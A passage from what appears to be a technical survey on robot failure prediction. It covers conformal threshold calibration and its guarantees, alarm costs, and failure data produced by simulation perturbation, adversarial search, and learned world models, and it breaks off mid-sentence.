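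The appendix's formula for the constant threshold, taken literally, gives an infinite value at the other nine targets. The thresholds in the experiments must have been finite, because logpZO with a constant threshold caught every failure in the chair task at all ten targets. Using the highest calibration score instead would be sensible, but it limits false alarms to 9.1%, not 1%. In simulation, an even split of the 50 rollouts leaves 25 to set the width, which is enough for targets of 4% and above.

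FIPER also used the same rollouts to train and calibrate its novelty score. A network usually fits its training data best, so those rollouts tend to have lower scores than new successes would, and the threshold comes out too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate rollouts, but report that using the same rollouts for both worked well in practice.

The same shortage affects the real-robot tests of Xu and colleagues, who aimed for a 5% false alarm rate throughout. In five of their eight setups, they had only 12 to 18 successes for setting the band width. With twelve successes, the lowest false alarm rate they could support is 7.7%. They also found that changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, because with so few rollouts several targets lead to the same threshold.

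### What the guarantee covers

Calibrating on enough separate rollouts guarantees that the probability of any alarm during a new successful rollout is at most α, provided that the new rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration set and lasts no longer than the calibrated period. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* proves this for STAC, and Römer and colleagues prove it for FIPER.

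The limit on false alarms applies to successful rollouts as a whole, so the rate can be higher in some kinds of scene. If a tenth of successful rollouts take place in evening light, half of those could trigger alarms and the overall rate would still be 5%, as long as no other successful rollouts triggered any. The guarantee also doesn't cover new tasks because, as Park and colleagues point out, rollouts of unseen tasks are by definition unavailable for calibration.

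The guarantee also does not limit the miss rate, and more successes would not change that. The proof uses *A* for an alarm, *S* for a successful rollout and *F* for a failed one.

1. A method that uses only successes chooses an alarm rule for which P(*A* | *S*) ≤ α.
2. Its data would have been the same whatever scores failures have, so it would have chosen the same rule.
3. Failed rollouts might have the same distribution of scores as successful ones. In that case P(*A* | *F*) = P(*A* | *S*) ≤ α.
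4. The miss rate is then 1 − P(*A* | *F*), which is at least 1 − α.

A rule with a 5% false alarm rate could miss 95% of failures if they score like successes, and successful rollouts alone cannot rule this out. It could miss even more if failures score lower than successes, as when a robot confidently stops moving. To guarantee a miss rate below 5% from successes alone, a predictor would have to raise an alarm in at least 95% of successful rollouts.

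Theoretical work on out-of-distribution detection has found related limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems but also gives conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that detection cannot be perfect when normal and abnormal data overlap. One of its positive results requires the normal data to fill a convex region that abnormal data never enter, a condition that robot failures are unlikely to meet.

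The proof describes the worst case, and real scores often do much better. Rolland and colleagues tested a score that compares each object's path with its path in demonstrations. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Thresholds set from successes gave 0.68 on one dataset and 0.64 on another, while the best possible thresholds, chosen using the failures, gave 0.75 and 0.72. The loss in accuracy from calibrating without failures was fairly small here, but measuring it required labelled failures.

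### What real failures would buy

A few real failures make it possible to limit the miss rate as well. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply the ranking argument to failures instead of successes. Suppose a team has *n* failed rollouts and notes the highest score in each. It sets the threshold so that even the failure with the lowest of these values would have raised an alarm. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls below all the others with probability 1/(*n* + 1). To keep the miss rate at or below ε, the team needs

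*n* ≥ 1/ε − 1.

| Limit on the miss rate | Failures needed | Rollouts needed if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 450 |
| 5% | 19 | 950 |
| 1% | 99 | 4,950 |

With these minimum numbers of failures, the threshold depends entirely on the failure that was hardest to detect, which can make it very low. To reduce false alarms, Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5/ε − 1 failures, or 29 for a 5% limit.

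They also prove that too few failures make the guarantee useless. With *n* failures, a warning system that relies only on how scores rank must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (*n* + 1)ε. To limit misses to 1%, a team with 20 failures would have to accept false alarms in at least 79% of successes. With no failures, the formula gives 1 − ε, as in the proof above.

Nineteen failures are enough for a conformal guarantee that the miss rate is at most 5% on average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 19, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% is a stronger result, and it takes 59 failures with no misses. Luo and colleagues argue that the conformal guarantee suits a driver who will face at most one collision better than a company with a large fleet. The same concern applies to a company whose robots all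 share one threshold, because if that threshold happens to be too high, every robot will miss too many failures.

One test used a network that predicts whether a robot will pick up an object, on a dataset of synthetic objects. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When random numbers replaced the network's output, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate was 90% to 95%. The guarantee holds even for a worthless score because the system can meet the limit by raising alarms almost all the time.

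This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of successes in the data, so a team can collect extra failures without distorting it. But the collected failures must have the same mix of types as failures in real use. For example, a team can't use nine dropped objects to estimate how often the predictor will miss a badly placed object.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees fail when the robot's situation no longer resembles the calibration set. Ward and colleagues list several causes, including changes in the surroundings or in operators' habits, worn hardware, and drifting sensors.

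Xu and colleagues got too many alarms on the real robot after changing the scene, so they calibrated a new band on successes in the changed scene. For the spill task with a green towel and a diffusion policy, they used 14 successes just to set the band's width. That policy succeeded in about 52% of rollouts there, so collecting 14 successes would also produce about 13 failures. A team that recalibrated this way would no longer lack failures, since 13 would be enough to set a 10% limit on the miss rate in that scene.

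Another remedy is to vary the conditions before calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added rollouts with clutter, new objects or reworded instructions to the calibration set of SAFE, a classifier that does train on failures. The tests used a real arm under conditions that differed more strongly from the original ones. The wider calibration set raised F1, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, from 0.41 to 0.45 with one policy and left it at about 0.75 with another. An alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.73 with the first policy and 0.77 with the second, so wider calibration alone did not make SAFE useful on this measure. *SAFECAST* does not assume that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with the originals, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

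### The best-scoring threshold has no guarantee

Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold for FIPER: the constant value, the band, and a separate threshold for each moment, equal to that moment's mean score plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

| Threshold | Limits false alarms on familiar successes? | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Detection time (fraction of rollout) |
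|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate for each moment | No | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The third type of threshold does not limit false alarms over a whole rollout, because every moment is another chance to raise one. If each successful rollout had 20 independent moments with a 5% chance of an alarm at each, about 64% of these rollouts would have at least one false alarm. The real figure is lower because scores at neighbouring moments are usually similar. This threshold still scored highest on time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early alarms. FIPER's headline results use it, so the conformal guarantee that the paper proves does not apply to them.

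The other two types also exceeded their targets, which averaged 5.5%. Römer and colleagues blame the unfamiliar conditions in their tests and suggest that larger, separate calibration sets might help.

### How failures return through tuning

FIPER needs no failures to fit its scores or calculate a threshold, but Römer and colleagues used failures to choose its settings. They tried summing each score over windows of 1 to 50 decisions, with all three threshold types, then reported the combination with the highest time-weighted accuracy across the five test environments, which can't be calculated without rollouts labelled as failures.

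The choice of window matters a great deal. The best window was one decision for FIPER's novelty score on its own, 15 for logpZO and STAC, and 45 for action-chunk entropy. The researchers tuned the competing methods in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. But choosing settings by test results tends to overstate accuracy, as does picking the best novelty score afterwards. A team with no failures couldn't repeat the search and would have to borrow FIPER's windows of 25 and 50 decisions and hope that they suit its own robot.

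Xu and colleagues made a similar choice. When a score could use observations, actions or both, they picked the inputs that performed best. In a fairer test, researchers would choose all settings on some tasks and then measure accuracy on others whose failures they had not yet looked at.

### Choosing an alarm rate from its costs

Conformal prediction can be used to set a threshold for a false alarm rate of 1% or 10%, but not to choose between those rates. The choice depends on the consequences of missed failures and false alarms. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms in surgery or on an assembly line shared with people, and fewer in a warehouse, where a misplaced object is often harmless but someone has to check every alarm.

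Suppose a needless takeover costs $1 of an operator's time, and a missed failure costs a certain amount more than one that the operator prevents. If a share π of rollouts fail, the expected cost per rollout is

π × (miss rate) × (extra cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × (false alarm rate) × $1.

The next table applies FIPER's measured rates to the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts with 20 failures.

| Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs $5 | If $20 | If $100 |
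|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 20 | 0 | $100 | $400 | $2,000 |
| Constant | 8.2 | 127 | $168 | $291 | $947 |
| Band | 5.6 | 157 | $185 | $269 | $717 |
| Separate for each moment | 1.8 | 343 | $352 | $379 | $523 |

If a miss costs $5, switching the predictor off is cheapest. The band is cheapest at $20 per miss, and the most sensitive threshold is cheapest at $100. Moving from the band to the most sensitive threshold prevents 3.8 more failures but adds 186 false alarms, so it saves money only if a miss costs more than about $49.

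A better score can save more money than a better threshold. With the 10% miss rate and 4% false alarm rate from Luo and colleagues' grasping test, the total cost at $20 per miss would be only $79. But grasping is a different task, and Luo and colleagues had failures to calibrate with.

The operator's time sets another limit. If each robot completes one rollout a minute and each alarm takes a minute to handle, one person can handle at most 60 alarms an hour. The band would produce about 10 alarms an hour per robot, counting real ones, so one person could look after five robots at most. With the most sensitive threshold, the limit would be two. The practical limits are lower because alarms arrive at irregular times, and a second robot may need help while the operator is busy with the first.

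A team can work backwards from this load to a false alarm rate. Ten such robots complete about 588 successful rollouts an hour, so keeping false alarms to 12 an hour requires a rate of about 2%. Calibrating the threshold for that rate takes at least 49 successful rollouts. The team can set its operator's workload this way without any recorded failures, but it can't work out how many failures will occur without raising an alarm.

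## Failures made by perturbing demonstrations in simulation

In a simulator, a robot can drop a glass thousands of times at no cost beyond computing time. The usual way to make failures there is to take a demonstration that works and spoil one part of it:

1. A program records a successful demonstration and splits it into phases, such as approaching a cup, grasping it, lifting it and putting it down. Each phase ends at a target position for the arm, called a keyframe.
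2. The program alters one phase. It may shift a keyframe, leave the gripper open, release the cup early, send the arm to the wrong object or swap the order of two phases.
3. It replays the whole task with the alteration.
4. The simulator checks whether the cup ended up in the right place, and that result becomes the label.

The last step is essential because many altered replays still succeed. For example, a gripper that opens to 8 cm can be up to 2 cm off centre and still close around a cube 4 cm wide. If the program draws sideways shifts evenly between −10 and 10 cm, a fifth of the shifted replays will succeed. Labelling every altered replay as a failure would mislabel that fifth and train the predictor to raise alarms for small, harmless errors.

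Scripting the mistake also lets researchers know exactly when it happens, which may be long before the failure is visible. For example, an object may slip during transport because the gripper grasped it badly several steps earlier.

### AHA and FailSafe

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) introduced the first large dataset of this kind. Its program, FailGen, works with RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. FailGen scripts seven mistakes: the gripper does not close, lets go too soon, moves to the wrong position, turns by the wrong amount, or does not turn at all, or the robot performs steps in the wrong order or handles the wrong object. It tries each mistake at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success check to find which combinations make the task fail.

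This produced about 49,000 image-text pairs from 79 tasks. Each pair contains a grid of camera images, a question about whether the current step succeeded, and an answer that explains any mistake. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on these pairs, along with 765,000 ordinary examples of answering questions about images and locating objects, so that the model would keep its general knowledge.

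The larger version of the model judged 70% of examples correctly on ten new RLBench tasks, 100% in a second simulator and 64% on recordings of a real arm. GPT-4o scored 61%, 97% and 57% after being shown five worked examples. The real-robot figures are hard to interpret because four other general models scored between 0% and 2% on the same recordings. If those models always answered "yes, it succeeded", nearly all the examples must have been failures, and a model that always answered "no" would have scored close to 100%.

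*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) added recovery actions to the failure data. In the ManiSkill simulator, its program shifts or rotates one keyframe, or freezes the arm for a while, then continues with the remaining phases. It keeps the replay only if the task fails. It then picks a position on the failed path and a correct position to return to, and replays the task through both. If the task now succeeds, the program saves the move from the first position to the second as a recovery action. Three tasks (picking up, pushing and stacking a cube) yielded 131,000 failure examples with recovery actions, plus about 56,000 examples without failures.

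The resulting model is closer to a failure predictor than AHA is, because it checks the robot every 10 steps and can correct the arm before the task fails. It correctly distinguished failures from successes in 91% of 1,712 examples from 20 new starting arrangements, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. However, about 76% of the examples were failures, since Qwen2.5-VL scored 24% by answering "no failure" every time. Always answering "failure" would therefore have scored about 76%, higher than GPT-4o.

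The corrections did help simulated robots. One vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts with them and 68 without them. A weaker one, OpenVLA, improved from 11 successes to 28.

Keeping only replays that fail gives correct labels, but it can leave a lopsided mix of error types. For picking up a cube, the FailSafe dataset has 15,870 examples of horizontal shifts, 189 of wrong rotations and none of vertical shifts. Either the other errors rarely made the task fail or the script rarely produced them. In both cases, a predictor trained on this data gets few or no examples of them.

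### Guardian and edited real recordings

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) combines simulated failures with real recordings because simulated images look different from real ones. The simulated part covers 52 RLBench tasks and includes execution failures, in which the robot carries out a step badly, and planning failures, in which the list of steps is wrong.

The real-robot part of the data starts from successful recordings in BridgeData V2, a public dataset. Pacaud and colleagues could not replay a real recording with one movement changed, and they judged image-editing models too unreliable about physics to fake the result, so they changed the instruction or the final image instead. In some examples, they kept the images and rewrote the instruction, so that a robot putting a carrot in a pot might appear to have been told to put it beside the pot. In others, they replaced the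 final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use similar methods to train a model that scores a robot's progress. They pair videos with instructions for other tasks, and play part of a successful video backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work.

These edits give realistic images of robots that did nothing wrong. A model can learn from them to compare an outcome with an instruction, but not what a slipping grasp looks like.

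The full dataset has over 36,000 examples, half of them failures. Guardian, a model with eight billion parameters, compares images from before and after each step, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The table shows its accuracy on real recordings it was not trained on.

| Test | Examples | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, execution | 153 | 80% | 86% |
| RoboFail, planning | 30 | 67% | 70% |
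| UR5-Fail, execution | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, planning | 140 | 85% | 89% |
| RoboVQA, execution | 357 | 79% | 85% |

The UR5-Fail execution row is the most relevant because those failures happened while a policy was controlling a real arm autonomously. The UR5-Fail planning errors are scripted, and people staged the RoboFail failures by steering the robot. Guardian only tied with GPT-4o on the UR5-Fail execution failures.

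Training on simulated failures alone did not improve the model's accuracy on real recordings. Averaged over the three real test sets, accuracy was 71% before any failure training, 69% after training on simulated failures, 72% after training on edited real recordings and 82% after training on both. On RoboVQA, training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy from 75% to 66%. Some of the gain from combining the two may come from having more data, since accuracy also rose with dataset size.

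Guardian was best at catching obvious mistakes. It caught 96% of execution failures where nothing had changed, which is unsurprising if many of those examples contained the same image twice. It caught only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Overall, it caught 76% of failed executions and wrongly rejected 9% of successful ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts with 20 failures, it would catch about 15 failures and raise 88 false alarms, even if each rollout had only one step to check.

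Guardian was still useful on a real robot. Pacaud and colleagues let a policy retry or replan up to three times whenever Guardian reported a failure. Over three tasks, successes rose from 34 to 44 in 60 ordinary attempts, and from 9 to 38 in 60 attempts during which a person moved or swapped the objects. With the same underlying model but no training on artificial failures, successes rose only to 25 in the disturbed attempts and fell to 28 in the ordinary ones, because the model often mistook successes for failures.

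### Searching for failures instead of scripting them

A script produces only the mistakes its author thought of. A search can find others by changing the robot's surroundings and running the policy to see where it fails.

One such method comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to control the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft, and rewarded the search for causing a failure. A large enough disturbance can make almost any system fail, so the search looks for the most likely path to failure. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *p* is its probability density, the search tries to

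maximise Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ), subject to the run ending in failure.

Suppose random bumps move a cup sideways at each of three steps. The bumps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the robot misses the cup once it is 3 cm out of place. A single 3 cm bump lowers the log probability by 3²/2 = 4.5, while three 1 cm bumps lower it by 3 × 1²/2 = 1.5. The three small bumps are e³, or about 20, times as likely, so the search ranks them higher. How accurate this ranking is depends on how well the assumed distribution matches real bumps.

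Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They found the most likely ways for aircraft to come dangerously close despite the system and reported them to its developers. The method is better suited to safety testing than to collecting training data, because a predictor needs many different failures, not just the most likely one.

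*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapts learned search to robot arms. A network is first trained on a limited set of labelled rollouts, so that conditions with similar outcomes have similar features. A second network then learns to move through this feature space towards likely failures. The method found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than vision-language models did, but the search runs no new rollouts, so someone still has to try the suggested conditions to get recordings. The method also needs some labelled failures to start with.

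*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to generate training data for a monitor. The search puts a hazardous or fragile object near the path of a simulated arm and runs the policy. If the arm doesn't hit or grab the object, the search moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest and tries again. Within 10 rounds, this triggered the intended unsafe behaviour in up to 95.5% of rollouts, depending on the policy. Zhang and colleagues then trained a monitor on the policy's internal features from these rollouts. The monitor cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by up to 59.5%.

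Such a search records the policy's own behaviour, which a scripted replay can't do. But the labels mark unsafe behaviour rather than task failure, and the robot completed the task in some of the unsafe rollouts. The monitor's success against deliberately placed hazards also doesn't show how well it would handle a slipping grasp.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict, without a simulator, which conditions will make a policy fail. They use an image generator to edit the first camera image of ordinary rollouts, for example by changing the lighting or adding a bin, and calculate a novelty score for each image from the policy's features. They set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images scoring above it matches the policy's normal failure rate. The share of edited images scoring above it is the predicted failure rate in the new conditions.

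They checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, covering 12 changes and two diffusion policies. The predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. In one example, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method can't predict problems that don't show up in camera images, such as a heavier object.

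Edited images can show where to collect recordings of failures, though they are not such recordings themselves. At a 10% success rate, collecting 50 failures takes about 56 rollouts. However, all of these rollouts would involve the altered table, and only about six would be successes from which the predictor could learn that the altered table alone is not a failure.

### What scripts and simulators get wrong

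Scripted perturbations miss some common failures. In the Siemens packaging trials, robots often grasped several bags at once, which is not among AHA's seven mistakes. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their model's explanations stay close to the failures it trained on, and suggest running trained policies in simulation and collecting whatever failures occur. Lin and colleagues say FailSafe handles errors in the arm's motion but not yet errors involving objects.

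A simulated failure may look different from the real failure it is named after. FailGen makes an object slip by opening the gripper shortly after it has closed. In a real slip, the fingers often stay closed or close further as the object slips out. A predictor that receives the gripper's position could learn to associate slips with an unexpected opening and miss real ones.

Scripted failures also differ from a learned policy's failures in what happens afterward. After a scripted missed grasp, the motion planner usually continues through the placing motion with an empty gripper. A learned policy might pause, try again or drift into a position outside its training data. No policy chooses the actions in a scripted replay, so there are no competing action chunks to compare and no denoising steps to measure. Scripted replays therefore can't train a predictor on the warning signs specific to diffusion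 and flow-matching policies.

Accurate physics matters most for near misses. Simulators use simplified models of friction and contact, so a nut held by its edge may stay put in simulation but fall in reality, and the replay then mislabels the attempt. Near misses are also the examples that would best teach a predictor the boundary between success and failure. Cloth, cables and bags of loose parts are even harder to simulate, because calculating how they bend and shift takes a lot of computation. FailSafe's three training tasks use only rigid cubes.

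A more accurate simulator can help, but it takes more computation to run. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search for failures in a faster, less accurate simulator and then adapt them to an accurate one. This takes far fewer steps in the accurate simulator than searching there from the start, but it does not correct errors that both simulators share.

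Pacaud and colleagues checked whether their scripted mistakes resemble those a policy makes. They ran a policy on 92 RLBench tasks, examined three failures from each, and found a similar mix of failure types. This supports their choice of scripts for that policy, but because they made the comparison in simulation, it could not reveal errors in the simulator's physics.

The designer also decides how common failures are in the data. The FailSafe dataset has 2.3 failures for every success. If a classifier trained on that mix gave a 90% probability of failure, correcting it for a policy that fails 2% of the time would lower it to about 7%.

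### FailBench: testing on other people's failures

A model can do well on artificial failures by learning how they were made. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests for this with 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Just over half the attempts failed, and three quarters of those failures happened naturally. Each of 13 models judged whether a finished attempt had succeeded, using the instruction and a visual record of the attempt. This should be easier than predicting failure partway through, because the outcome has already happened.

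The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, and Gemma-4-31B had 75%. Neither was trained specifically to detect failures. Scores varied widely between sources, as this selection shows.

| Source | Where the failures came from | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | People staged them | 72% | 95% |
| UR5-Fail | A policy on a real arm | 66% | 84% |
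| RoboArena | Several policies in different laboratories | 62% | 73% |
| BotFails | People staged them | 61% | 75% |
| RH20T | Human operators' accidents | 57% | 71% |
| REASSEMBLE | Human operators' accidents during assembly | 52% | 60% |

Natural failures were harder overall. Gemini 3 Flash averages 81% on the four real-robot sources with staged or edited failures and 73% on the six with natural ones, while Gemma-4-31B averages 81% and 71%. The sources also differ in their tasks and cameras, which may explain part of the gap.

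Five of the models had special training in detecting robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, and none did better than the model it started from.

| Model | Main source of its training failures | Before failure training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Simulated failures and edited real recordings | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| RoboReward | Real recordings with changed instructions | 67.5% | 61.9% |
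| ViFailback | Real failures under human control | 67.5% | 58.7% |
| RoboFAC | Mostly simulated failures | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| FailSense | Recordings with mismatched instructions | 50.6% | 50.3% |

The model trained on real failures had the largest drop in performance, so simulation can't be the only problem. Its training data came from one type of robot and one camera view, which suggests that narrow data caused much of the drop. Testing in simulation was not misleading in itself, since the 13 models ranked in almost the same order on the two simulated sources as on the real ones. Both simulated sources contain natural failures of policies.

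Guardian outperformed the model it started from on the two sources its own developers had created, scoring 74% and 85% compared with 58% and 56%. On the other 11 sources, it scored 60% and the original model 64%. The developers' two sources are also the only ones that provide just a first and last image, the format Guardian trained on. Its weaker results elsewhere could therefore come from unfamiliar scenes, unfamiliar video input or both.

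The RoboFAC model shows the effect of a designer choosing the share of failures in the data. RoboFAC reports 80.6% accuracy on real recordings, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures. On 60 recordings from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, giving a balanced accuracy of 53%.

The models had the most trouble judging physical contact. They did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on REASSEMBLE, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual errors, such as grippers that closed on nothing, though they did not label every attempt by the kind of evidence needed to judge it.

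In one attempt, grapes appeared to be inside the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and labeled the attempt a "success". In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described the apple as in the bowl. When the images were unclear, the model tended to default to success. Longer reasoning did not seem to help, since the model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

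Cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 77.3% to 79.7%, but its score on REASSEMBLE rose only from 57% to 59%. Four of the 14 sources also include force measurements or sound, which might reveal a contact that the cameras miss, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested the models on images alone.

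## Failures generated by learned world models

A simulator needs a hand-built copy of the scene, and its images look different from a real camera's. A learned world model avoids both problems because it predicts video directly. Ward and colleagues used a world model as a monitor, with its uncertainty as the novelty score. World models can also produce training data.

The model receives a real camera image and a sequence of robot actions, then generates the frames that should follow. Many current models work like the diffusion and flow-matching policies described earlier, except that they turn noise into video instead of an action chunk. To get a failure, an engineer supplies a bad action sequence. For example, the engineer can take the first image and the actions from a recording of a robot putting a lid on a pot, then change the actions so that the gripper closes too late. The model should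 then generate a video in which the gripper closes on nothing and the lid stays on the table, even though no robot ever made that mistake.

### Spoiling a successful recording

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents Dream2Fix, a system that uses a learned world model to generate failures and needs only successful demonstrations as input. It alters the actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, so that the gripper closes late, closes too weakly, stays open or arrives off to one side. The researchers chose these four mistakes because current world models can reproduce them reliably, so the model's abilities limit which failures the data contains.

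Automatic checks then screen each clip. A vision-language model compares the clip with the original success to confirm that it shows a failure and has no severe visual errors. Another network estimates from the images how the gripper moved and compares that with the commanded motion. The remaining checks look for unsafe joint movements and for points in the scene that jump between frames. All the checks together reject 41.9% of clips, leaving more than 120,000 failures, each paired with a correction.

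The researchers used this data to train a vision-language model to judge attempts and propose corrections. Its correction accuracy, which gives partial credit, was 81.3% on generated clips but only 47.2% on 100 real recordings, which was still the best of seven models. When it only had to tell success from failure, it scored 95% on generated clips and 82% on real recordings, down from 93% on the real recordings before this training. The result is no evidence that the generated data improved failure detection, although a model that tended to answer "fail" would have had an advantage if most of the real recordings were failures.

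### Reusing the motion of a real failure

Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, start from recorded failures instead of invented mistakes. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, takes the faulty motion from a failed recording, called the donor, and inserts it into a successful one, called the host:

1. They fine-tune a pretrained world model, Cosmos3-Nano, on successes and failures of their own robot. The model practises predicting video from motion and motion from video.
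2. Vision-language models mark the task steps, failures and recoveries in each recording, with start and end times.
3. The researchers match a donor with a host at the same step of the task and replace part of the host's motion with the donor's faulty motion.
4. The world model generates a 3.2-second video from the host's first image, the altered motion and a neutral description of the task.
5. The labelling programs mark what the video shows, even if it differs from the intended failure.
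6. Human reviewers check the videos and remove those with implausible events or visual errors.

The third step can use relative movements instead of absolute positions. If the matrix *T*ₜ describes the gripper's position and orientation at time *t*, the movement to the next moment is *T*ₜ⁻¹*T*ₜ₊₁. If the donor gripper moved 5 cm to the left and opened too early, the gripper in the host scene does the same from its own starting position, so the object may land on a table instead of in a bin. Engineers can also shift the motion to vary where the mistake happens.

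The main test used a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and puts it on a stack. The training data had 66 real episodes, 29 of which included a failure. Santhosh and colleagues paired 27 of those failures with two hosts each and generated each pairing twice from different noise, which gave 108 clips. Of these, 75 showed a usable failure, 69 of the intended kind and six of another.

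They then trained failure detectors with and without the 75 clips and tested them on a separate recording session, which had 41 clean episodes and 33 episodes containing 36 failures.

| Training data | Failures caught | Average precision | Clean episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| 66 real episodes, balanced examples | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
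| 66 real episodes, failures weighted five times | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| 66 real episodes and 75 generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, much like the area described earlier. The generated clips seem to have helped in a way that extra weight on real failures did not, but the test was small. Five clean episodes set off an alarm in one detector but not the other. If the clips made no difference, all five alarms would come from the same detector about 6% of the time. Zero alarms in 41 clean episodes is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 7%, which would mean about 69 false alarms among the 980 successes in the earlier example.

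Some of the researchers' choices may have made the test easier. They corrected labels and excluded recordings after inspecting false positives. They also left out one recording in which the robot dropped a reel during transport, because that failure was outside their three categories. The detector uses the last 1.2 seconds of video and reports only failures already in progress, so these results do not show that it can warn of a failure before it starts.

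A follow-up used three tasks, chosen after an initial screening, from ViFailback, the dataset of real failures under human control. The table shows the share of failures that two sizes of vision-language model caught without and with generated clips.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a black box | 93% → 100% | 98% → 100% |
| Put a vial and a test tube into a rack | 53% → 53% | 43% → 48% |
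| Put a can into a drawer and close it | 83% → 97% | 94% → 97% |

The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 120 failures and 15 successes per task in which the models classified every success correctly. If that is what happened, the models missed about half the rack failures and raised no false alarms, but 15 successes are too few to measure the false alarm rate well. The rack task requires precise placement, which the models in FailBench also judged poorly.

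FailureGen cannot help a team that has no recorded failures, because it needs them both to adapt the world model and to serve as donors for the generated clips. The 75 industrial clips came from only 23 recorded failures, so they add new scenes and outcomes but few new kinds of mistake.

### Why bad actions can produce videos of success

A world model trained mostly on successes often generates a success even when the actions should fail. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this optimism bias in *MiraBench*. They altered successful actions in six ways, such as weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and measured how often the generated video still showed a failure. The DreamDojo model showed the failure in 48.7% of cases. Fine-tuning it on successful recordings of one robot raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but it then showed the failure in only 23.1%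 of the altered cases. A version seven times as large showed it in only 12.8%, with or without the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a world model on successes, as a team with no recorded failures might do, could therefore make it worse at generating failures.

The errors are largest where the robot touches something. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, about half of them related to failures, and measured how far objects in the generated video were from their true positions. Repeating the first frame as a still image gave an average error of 9.4 pixels. The best model's error was 8.4, and two models did worse than the still image. Cosmos3-Nano, the model that FailureGen adapts, had an error of 9.1 pixels for objects. Its error for the gripper was only 5.9 pixels, compared with 9.5 for the still image. A generated clip can therefore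 show the right robot motion while the object barely reacts, which is a serious flaw if the failure is an object slipping or tipping over.

A world model needs examples of both successful and failed grasps. Cosmos3-Nano's object error fell to 6.5 pixels after further training on simulated grasps, nearly half from failed attempts, with extra weight on objects and points of contact. In a separate comparison, training only on successful holds gave an error of 12.8 pixels when the gripper closed without securing the object. Replacing half of that data with such failures lowered the error to 10.5 pixels but slightly worsened predictions of firmly held objects.

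A world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still generate some failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows examples from such a model in which the robot stops short of a target or drifts away after contact. However, these are selected examples, and stopping short is visible from the robot's motion alone, which world models predict better than the motion of objects.

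Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a mathematical reason for the bias. Suppose the training data contains only one action *a* = π(*x*) for each scene *x*. For any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*), there is another one,

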